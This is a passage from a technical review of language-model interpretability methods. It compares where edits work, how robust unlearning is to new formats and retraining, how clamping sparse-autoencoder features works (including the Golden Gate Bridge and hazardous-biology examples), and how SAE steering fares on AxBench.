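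The counterexample is a toy network from the original paper. It maps an input x to three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Copying h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of this direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using that vector raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original change. The test for illusions therefore labels a genuine direction an illusion.

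However, this depends on how one scales the shortened vector. Swaps along a direction normally use a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. But the direction Makelov and colleagues built as their illusory example, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes too. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects it, and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves that same direction. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test works in a language model.

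Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2 Small's prediction only 4.2% of the time, compared with a success rate of about 85% in their work on Alpaca. They regard this as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit measure can show a fall of about 50% when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which makes no practical difference. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so three with effects of this size could together reverse the prediction.

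Their objection to the experiments on factual recall is stronger. In those experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could pass this test, because training only has to make the model return one particular answer.

This is a good reason not to interpret those directions, but it does not justify using a successful edit to infer where a behaviour is stored. ROME also optimises its change for one fact and one fixed answer. If many directions can produce that answer, it is unsurprising that edits at many layers can too. Both groups also found name position in the residual stream after layer 8, where swaps changed the prediction about 70 to 75% of the time. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking any learned direction by other means.

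### Testing edits with new formats and retraining

Most of these results measure success on prompts much like those used to make the edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location matters more under harder tests. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and compared three main ways of choosing what to train:

- Fact-lookup layers are MLP layers that add information about the subject to the residual stream. For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. For CounterFact, they first found the components that turn stored information into an answer, and then the MLPs that feed those components.
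- Traced components are those with the largest effect on the output, according to causal tracing or attribution patching. They tend to lie in later layers.
- Random components served as a baseline.

All three selections contained the same number of parameters. Guo and colleagues also trained all the MLPs, and the whole model. They used ordinary fine-tuning towards the new answers, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and general text prediction.

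One task changed the sport that the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. All the choices of where to edit did about equally well on the prompt used in training. When the model was asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format, edits to the fact-lookup layers produced the new sport more often than any other edits, by a margin of more than 40%. They were the only edits to carry over to the new format to any meaningful extent.

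A related task was to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often they still gave the right sport afterwards, along with their accuracy on MMLU:

| Parameters trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
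| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching. After the edit, the model never gave the right answer to the original prompt, but it picked that answer three times out of four when it was one of the options. We can't judge how robust edits to random components are here, because training those components failed to remove the facts. Tuning may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for the fact-lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model. For the random components, they used the settings found for causal tracing.

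Guo and colleagues tested whether the edits had removed the old facts or only hidden them. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits to traced components, but about 20% after edits to fact-lookup layers. The whole-model, all-MLP and random baselines were competitive with the fact-lookup layers, so the result is better evidence against training traced components than for training the fact-lookup layers in particular. On CounterFact, the test did little to separate the choices, because the models never recovered more than 7% of the old answers.

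They also trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They trained the probes on athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by tracing, probes in the early layers still found the original sport almost every time. Probes found the original sport least often after fact-lookup edits, and they detected the new sport in earlier layers. This is partly a result of the design, because an edit to later layers cannot change the activations before them. But where probes still find the old fact, it remains in the residual stream, and another prompt or some retraining might reach it. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well as training the fact-lookup layers.

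The multiple-choice results are the most convincing evidence that location matters. They support changing a fact in the layers that look it up, before the model writes it to the residual stream. They are compatible with Wang and Veitch's result, because the original prompt did not distinguish between most of the sites here either. Nobody has yet run comparable tests of new formats and retraining on Wang and Veitch's random-head edits.

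### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons are mixed. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether successful unlearning depends on updating particular parameters. They conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to succeed.

Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning the components that they had identified as important for a task with fine-tuning an equal number of random ones. In Mistral 7B, with 800 components and an arithmetic task, both did better than training the whole model, but the identified components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. They also tested unlearning, with these results:

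| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Errors on the unlearned task | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | Identified | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Continuing repeated patterns | Identified | 95.5% | 36.7% |
| Continuing repeated patterns | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |

Identifying components helped slightly more with the biology knowledge, which depends mainly on MLPs, than with continuing patterns, which depends mainly on attention. Chen and colleagues attribute this to attention components changing roles during training. As evidence, they fine-tuned the model without restrictions, identified the important components afterwards, then restarted from the original model and trained only those components. This worked considerably better on arithmetic. Location mattered in that experiment, but the useful components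 were the ones the model would rely on after training. The unlearning scores measure only ordinary accuracy, so they do not show whether either choice would resist retraining.

Two studies examined more than the model's output. One of them, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), identified "concept vectors", parameter vectors that encode particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. Removing the vectors themselves removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to extract it.

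In the other study, Boglioni and colleagues inserted personal details into known weights. Besides SimNPO, they tested AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that first locate the knowledge and then edit it. Neither changed the right weights with any precision, and after retraining, models edited with either method leaked many of the email addresses they were meant to forget. This is only limited evidence against layer selection, because they scattered the details at random over the eligible weights. About 15% of the eligible weights in any large matrix held details of the people to be forgotten, so no layer was the right one to choose. Their experiment tests whether methods can find individual weights, whereas Guo and colleagues compared whole components.

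Localisation may also be more reliable for layers than for individual modules. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) repeated its search for modules to unlearn with different random seeds. More than three quarters of the selected modules came from the same layers each time, but neighbouring modules often had similar causal influence and replaced each other between runs. So a repeatable search can identify a good region without showing that any one module in it is special.

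### What one can conclude from a working edit

A successful edit shows that changing the edited site is enough to produce the new behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. Showing that this site is better than others requires comparing it with random sites of the same size, using the best available edit at each. Otherwise, the comparison may only show which sites suit a particular editing method, as it did with the truthfulness heads.

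The claim that an edit works at only one site is stronger, because it requires edits elsewhere to fail. For truthfulness in Alpaca, editing any one of five heads works equally well, which rules this claim out. Whether the model normally uses a site is a separate question. The unedited model could do the computation at one site even if edits also work at others, so a successful edit elsewhere does not disprove that it does. Evidence must come from activations that the model really produces, for instance by copying a whole activation from one run to another.

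Someone who only wants to change a behaviour may just need a location where an edit is sufficient to change it, provided that the edit also holds up under new question formats and retraining. Wang and Veitch say that monitoring would require the location to be unique or at least necessary, because if developers watched 16 heads to check whether a model was being truthful, a change elsewhere could make it less truthful without showing up in those heads.

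## How clamping a sparse autoencoder feature works

SAE features usually have labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", whereas layers and heads have only numbers. A researcher or another language model writes the label after reading the passages that activate the feature most. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) separates the claim that the labelled concept is present in the text when the feature is active from the claim that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. The second claim doesn't follow from the first because, as Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function.

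The label is therefore a hypothesis about the feature's decoder direction, and clamping can test it. The researcher first predicts the effect, for example that a high value will make the model mention the bridge in answers about other subjects. They then clamp the feature and compare the result with that of clamping random features, to see whether any change of that size would have the same effect. They also clamp the feature on unrelated prompts to see what else it affects.

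### The operation and its algebra

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used:

1. Encode the activation h to get the feature activations z.
2. Decode z to get the reconstruction ĥ, and keep the error e = h − ĥ.
3. Replace zⱼ with the chosen value c and leave the other features alone.
4. Decode again, add e back, and let the later layers continue from the result.

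The decoder is linear, so changing zⱼ to c changes its output by (c − zⱼ)dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's decoder direction. With the error restored, the new activation is

h′ = ĥ + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ + e = h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

The other features, the decoder's bias and the error all cancel, so clamping is equivalent to adding a steering vector with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. The encoder affects the edit only by supplying zⱼ.

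Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and h = (3, 1.4). Feature j has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2, and a second feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 1.5. With no bias, the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) + (1.5, 0) = (2.7, 1.6), so the error is (0.3, −0.2). Clamping feature j to 10 changes the reconstruction to (7.5, 8), and adding the error back gives (7.8, 7.8). Adding 8 × (0.6, 0.8) directly to h gives the same result.

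Other interventions on a feature use the same direction but different amounts of it:

| Operation | Multiple of dⱼ added | zⱼ = 0 | zⱼ = 2 | zⱼ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | 10 − zⱼ | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Clamp to −20 where the feature is active | −20 − zⱼ if zⱼ > 0 | 0 | −22 | −25 |
| Scale by −3 | −4zⱼ | 0 | −8 | −20 |
| Ablate (clamp to 0) | −zⱼ | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Add a constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

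Ablating a feature removes only what the feature was contributing, so it has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. Scaling has no effect on those tokens either, and its effect on other tokens grows with the feature's activation. Clamping the feature to a high value has the largest effect on tokens where it was inactive.

Each of these operations affects more than one feature. In the example, the two decoder directions are not at right angles, so moving the activation along one also moves it along the other. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares a feature with many close neighbours in the dictionary to an isolated one, and finds that the first needs a much smaller coefficient to reach the same refusal threshold.

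### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known use of clamping is from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in other languages. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest observed activation at every token, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, published the same week, presented the effect to a general audience.

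Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum activation is nearly the same as adding a constant steering vector. If the maximum is m, then zⱼ lies between 0 and m, so the clamp adds between 9m and 10m times the decoder direction, depending on the input.

A feature for errors in code allowed a more specific test, because its label implies opposite effects when the feature is raised and when it is lowered. With the feature clamped to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and predicted the output that correct code would have produced. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though this result depended heavily on the exact prompt.

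Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features to values outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would normally be active together. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

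They also compared features with steering vectors made from a few example texts. In five of seven cases only the feature steered the model usefully, and in the other two both worked. They had picked the seven cases because feature steering worked in them, so the comparison favours features. They note that other ways of making steering vectors may do as well or better with more examples, and leave a rigorous comparison to future work.

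### Clamping to remove hazardous knowledge

Clamping a feature to a negative value may suppress knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B.

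One feature in Gemma 2B responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, Farrell and colleagues clamped it to a series of values wherever it was active:

- At 0, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99.
- At −5, little had changed. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall.
- By about −20, the model gave a wrong answer, C, a probability above 0.99. The clamp added very little loss on ordinary web text, and scores on unrelated MMLU questions held steady down to −30.

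The feature's highest activation on WMDP text was 10.88, so ablation subtracts at most 10.88 times the decoder direction. The encoder never produces negative values, so clamping the feature to −20 removes it and also adds a large vector in the opposite direction. The clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings. The model switched from one confident answer to another, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge might be expected to guess.

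Farrell and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they clamped randomly chosen features that were also active on the prompt. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but had large side effects. Only features related to biology changed the answer with small side effects, which supports their labels. In the second control, which used several features at once, the original features still determined when to intervene, but the clamp acted on other, random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this made unlearning much weaker and raised the loss on web text. In Gemma 2B, however, the random features worked as well as the original ones. The original features in that model may have been useful mainly for detecting biology text, after which any large vector would have had the same effect.

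For Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues selected 10 to 50 features that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely active on Wikipedia text. They compared clamping these features with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the weights to disrupt the model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them elsewhere. At similar levels of unlearning, clamping lowered scores on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. Clamping had fewer side effects than negative scaling, perhaps because scaling makes very large changes wherever a feature is strongly active.

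The benchmark is an imperfect measure of knowledge. For 39 of the 172 questions, Gemma 2B chose the correct answer in every ordering of the options even when the prompt left out the question, so the options alone were enough to identify the answer.

### Conditional clamping

The clamp that Farrell and colleagues used already depends on the input, since it acts only where a feature is active. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the condition stricter to reduce side effects. They selected features that were common in hazardous biology text and rare in harmless biology text, and tested two methods on the base version of Gemma 2 2B:

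- Clamp Prime clamps each selected feature to a negative value when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. The best version used five features and a value of −300.
- Refusal Clamp watches ten features. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it leaves them alone and clamps a different feature, one with a label related to refusal, to −500.

They justify the threshold by arguing that a rule that acts on any positive value would act too often. They report that at most 19% of features ever reached zero in their data, which is hard to reconcile with how these SAEs work. Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 set every activation below a learned threshold to exactly zero, and in the one Farrell and colleagues used, about 59 of 16,000 features were active on a typical token. The published settings for Clamp Prime also list the ordinary clamp, which acts on anything above zero. The higher threshold may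 therefore have contributed little to the results.

To compare methods, Khoriaty and colleagues calculate how much of the model's accuracy above chance (25%) remains:

R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

They cap R at 1 and multiply the R for MMLU by one minus the R for WMDP. A perfect method would score 1. These are the best runs for each method:

| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy | R on WMDP | R on MMLU | Combined score |
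|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.586 | 0.571 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.299 | 0.552 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.272 | 0.535 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Both clamping methods removed more of the target knowledge than RMU but preserved less other knowledge, and the three methods' combined scores are nearly equal. The MMLU figures cover only four subjects. One, human aging, overlaps with biology. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may favour their methods, because they used harmless biology text to choose features but Wikipedia text to train RMU.

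The success of Refusal Clamp is not evidence that the refusal label is correct. If the label were correct, a strongly negative clamp should make the model refuse less, but this clamp reduced accuracy on hazardous questions almost to chance. The model also produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it with adversarial suffixes, as did the RMU model. It seems more likely that a vector of this size disrupts the model whatever its direction. Clamping a random feature under the same condition would test this, but they report no such control.

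Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, decide whether to clamp based on the whole prompt instead of single tokens. They measure the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If this share is above the 95th percentile for ordinary text, they clamp all the selected features at every token. Otherwise, they change nothing. A passing mention of viruses in a history question would therefore usually not trigger clamping.

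They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only questions that the original model always answered correctly. Among settings that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy, their method reduced WMDP biology accuracy to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. They also changed how they select features, so the improvement may not come entirely from the new condition. In all these clamping methods, the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp.

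### When the label is wrong

Researchers usually label a feature from its strongest activations, which may not be typical. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical online post, accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits at very high activations, but points out that, by Anthropic's own measure, the typical passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that features became less specific at weaker activations, but argued that the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum can't settle the disagreement, because it tests the label only at extreme values.

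A feature's label can also correctly describe the input that activates it but fail to predict how amplifying it changes the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "primary" but makes Gemma 2 repeat "school" when strongly amplified.

In other cases, the effect depends on the value chosen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added different multiples of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Adding the direction reduced disclaimers from 87.5% of answers with no steering to 34.4% at +500 and none at +1,000, whereas it should have increased them if the label were right. At +500, the model often answered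 like a contemplative philosopher.

Most of those answers were also repetitive, so part of the drop reflects damage to the model. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence, because the answers at −200 were as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as expected from the feature's label, but the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent switches, so it is unclear how common they are.

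Better labels can improve steering considerably. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features in Gemma 2 9B with tags from Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and clamped the best matches. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers for fluency, relevance and use of the concept, several sets of these features scored about as well as LoRA. A sample of 100 features with existing automatic labels did much worse. Prompting the model to mention the concept still worked better than clamping, and it also improved with the new labels, probably because the new labels name simpler concepts. But on use of the concept alone, the new labels brought clamping's score close to that of prompting, which suggests that many of the old labels were wrong.

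### Split concepts and lost detail

SAE training does not ensure that each concept corresponds to one feature. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) write in *ClasSAE* that a concept may be split across several features, mixed with other concepts or missing from the dictionary. If several features carry a concept, ablating one may have no effect because the others compensate.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features in Qwen with labels related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three produced text that kept its format but had codes in place of content, such as a tomato soup recipe with "Vc. 100+" as a quantity. A strict detector found these codes in 7 of 72 answers. Five other sets of three features, matched for size and angle, damaged the text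 in other ways but never produced the codes in 360 answers. The three features have a joint effect that testing them one at a time would miss, but it also changes text unrelated to the concepts in their labels.

A larger dictionary might separate concepts better. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) fine-tuned four models on facts about invented authors. They then weakened the 50 to 500 features most specific to one author. Their selectivity score is the resulting increase in loss on that author divided by the increase on the others.

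| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 features | 2.34 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 features | 2.17 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 features | 2.03 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped in the two larger models shown here but not in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Large, the author to be forgotten and the other authors also shared fewer active features as the dictionary grew. Results varied considerably between layers, but no depth was consistently best across models.

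The improvement could also come from lower reconstruction error. Hatua and colleagues describe passing the decoder's output to the next layer without adding the reconstruction error back, and measure added loss against the original model. The detail lost in reconstruction therefore adds to the loss on every author and pulls the selectivity score towards 1. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, so they could score higher even if they separated the authors no better.

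This lost detail can be substantial. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained. When Farrell and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 2B with their reconstructions and changed nothing else, the loss on web text rose by 0.86, far more than their clamps added. Restoring the error avoids this increase, but it also restores any trace of the concept that the SAE failed to capture, which clamping a feature cannot remove.

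### Values outside the training range

Later layers learned to process the activations the model normally produces. Clamping a feature to −500 or to ten times its maximum gives them activations unlike any in training, so an unusual output may reflect the unfamiliar input and not the feature's meaning. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed models.

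Staying within the normal range avoids this problem but may have too little effect. Ablation had no effect on the question about bats. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamped hazard-related features to one or two times their average activation in cases where the model had correctly detected a hazard. It concluded that such methods could not correct the model's errors.

Random directions of the same size are a useful control for this kind of damage, but in Qwen they also reduced the variety of words in the answers by about a third. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common checks for broken text, which look for very short answers or one word repeated many times in a row, can miss the damage. When they added all three Qwen features at +500, these checks flagged none of the answers, although every answer was repetitive and the variety of words had fallen to 35% of normal.

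## Choosing features by what they do to the output

Case studies of a few features cannot show how often a feature's label predicts its effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other ways of steering on hundreds of concepts. The features did worse than prompting, fine-tuning and even a simple difference of averages.

### The AxBench results

For each layer they tested, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Google's SAE features for Gemma 2. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

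score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from their own runs on the benchmark. When they steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered correctly, then advised drinking responsibly. This answer was rated 2, 2 and 1, so it scored 1.5. With a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0.

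Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and scored the result on five others. The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing texts that contain the concept from texts that don't.

| Method | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 | Detection, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | – |
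| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.966 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.955 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.631 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.924 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.933 |

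The supervised methods had up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while an SAE feature came with only its label. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also used the examples to find the SAE feature whose activation best separated text containing the concept from text without it. This raised the detection score from 0.631 to 0.924 but did not improve steering. Linear probes also detected concepts well but steered even worse than SAE features.

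Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the features in the second-to-last row do track their concepts.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar gap for directions selected by a coefficient computed from activations. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. It also had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting.

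### Input and output scores

Arad and colleagues' explanation is that the features that best detect a concept are rarely the ones that make the model express it. To measure the two roles separately, they first work out which words a feature should promote by applying the model's output matrix to the feature's decoder direction, a technique called the logit lens. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens as a list, ℓ.

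For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and take the most strongly activating token from each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without steering. The steered run raises the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. In each run, they take the token from ℓ that the model ranks highest and compute

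P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

The rank makes little difference in practice. A token with a probability of 0.01 must be among the top 100, since no more than 100 tokens can be that likely. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is above 0.999 for such a token. The output score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the most likely of the feature's own words.

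The "primary" feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic of the text, and strong amplification makes the model repeat "school". A "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When this feature was amplified to a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The tokens that activate the feature most are not on its list of hair words, so a label based on those tokens could miss what the feature does.

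Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and features in the layers between scored low on both. The few features that scored high on both may be awkward to steer with; for example, one whose top word was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

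Selecting features by output score applies editing-aware localisation to individual features. It intervenes on each candidate and ranks them by the result, whereas a label based on activations describes only what the feature responds to. Each trial took about six seconds on one GPU, so testing a dictionary of 16,384 features would take a little over a day.

The trial is narrower than a layer sweep because it checks the feature against words read from its own decoder direction. Someone still has to judge whether those words fit the intended concept. The trial also uses a single prompt, and a feature may act differently on other prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts, since some features may have reusable effects and others scattered ones.

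In a first test, Arad and colleagues counted how many words from ℓ appeared in 20-token continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing features at random did not raise the average. But this test uses the same word lists as the output score, which gives the score an advantage. AxBench is a more independent test because its concepts come from separate labels.

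### Whether filtering drops concepts

Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench experiment on Gemma 2 9B and removed features whose output scores fell below various thresholds:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, SAE features score 0.546 with the strictest filter, compared with 0.602 for LoRA and 0.630 for ReFT-r1 in the original results. Arad and colleagues conclude that well-chosen features are comparable with supervised methods.

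Filtering raises the average by dropping concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, and the filter removes whole pairs without looking for a better feature for the same concept. The remaining features steer exactly as well as before, and the average over all 500 concepts is still 0.293. The averages for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts.

Arad and colleagues do not report how many pairs pass each threshold. In their sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. If 100 of the 500 concepts passed the strictest filter, the method would offer a feature for only one concept in five. The concepts that pass may also be easier ones, on which LoRA would score above its average too. A fair comparison would therefore test every method on the same subset.

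The order of averaging also raises Arad and colleagues' scores relative to Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then average over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers and then take the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score than the first method. For example, if one answer is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 by the first method. The second method averages the ratings to 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2.

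This probably explains part of the difference between the two unfiltered results at layer 20, 0.293 and 0.191. Arad and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of instructions and possibly to unstable ratings. They also used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report a nearly threefold improvement over the original AxBench figures, but in their own experiment the strictest filter raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

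*From Input to Output* (2026) measures the trade-off by plotting the average steering score against the share of 500 AxBench pairs that a filter keeps. In the paper's own filter, a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it does to the output. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the area under this filter's curve was 30.5% larger than under the output-score filter's, and the improvement over no filter was 23.2%. If both percentages refer to the area, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The area gives loose and strict filtering equal weight, so strict filtering by output score could still help.

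Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the output score played a limited role. They required a score of at least 0.001 from the features they matched with Stack Exchange tags, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. Most of the effect came from matching tags to activations, which seems to conflict with the view that activations are a poor guide to steering.

One possible reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each forum. This let them choose the concepts that the SAE captured most clearly, whereas AxBench sets its concepts in advance. Their good average therefore has the same coverage problem. They did not manage to steer well with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

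The output score is useful for rejecting features that do nothing, but the AxBench results do not show that SAE features can match LoRA on concepts chosen in advance.

### Adding neighbouring features

Some steering methods add hundreds of features at once. They rank the features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, keep the top k, and combine them:

v = Σ z̄ⱼ dⱼ (features of wanted examples) − Σ z̄ⱼ dⱼ (features of unwanted examples)

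Here z̄ⱼ is a feature's mean activation and dⱼ its decoder direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) show in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that the k top-ranked features are not always the best set. In one test, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next 100. Over 32 draws, some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

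They suspect that the SAE has split some concepts across several features with similar directions, and that a few of these rank low despite being useful. Their method, neighbour-integrated feature selection, tries to recover them:

1. Take the 2k highest-ranked features as a pool.
2. Go down the ranking. Add each feature to a core set, together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, as measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
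3. Stop when the core features and neighbours together number k.
4. Multiply each neighbour's mean activation by its highest similarity to any core feature.

A neighbour with a mean activation of 3 and a similarity of 0.4 therefore contributes 1.2 times its decoder direction.

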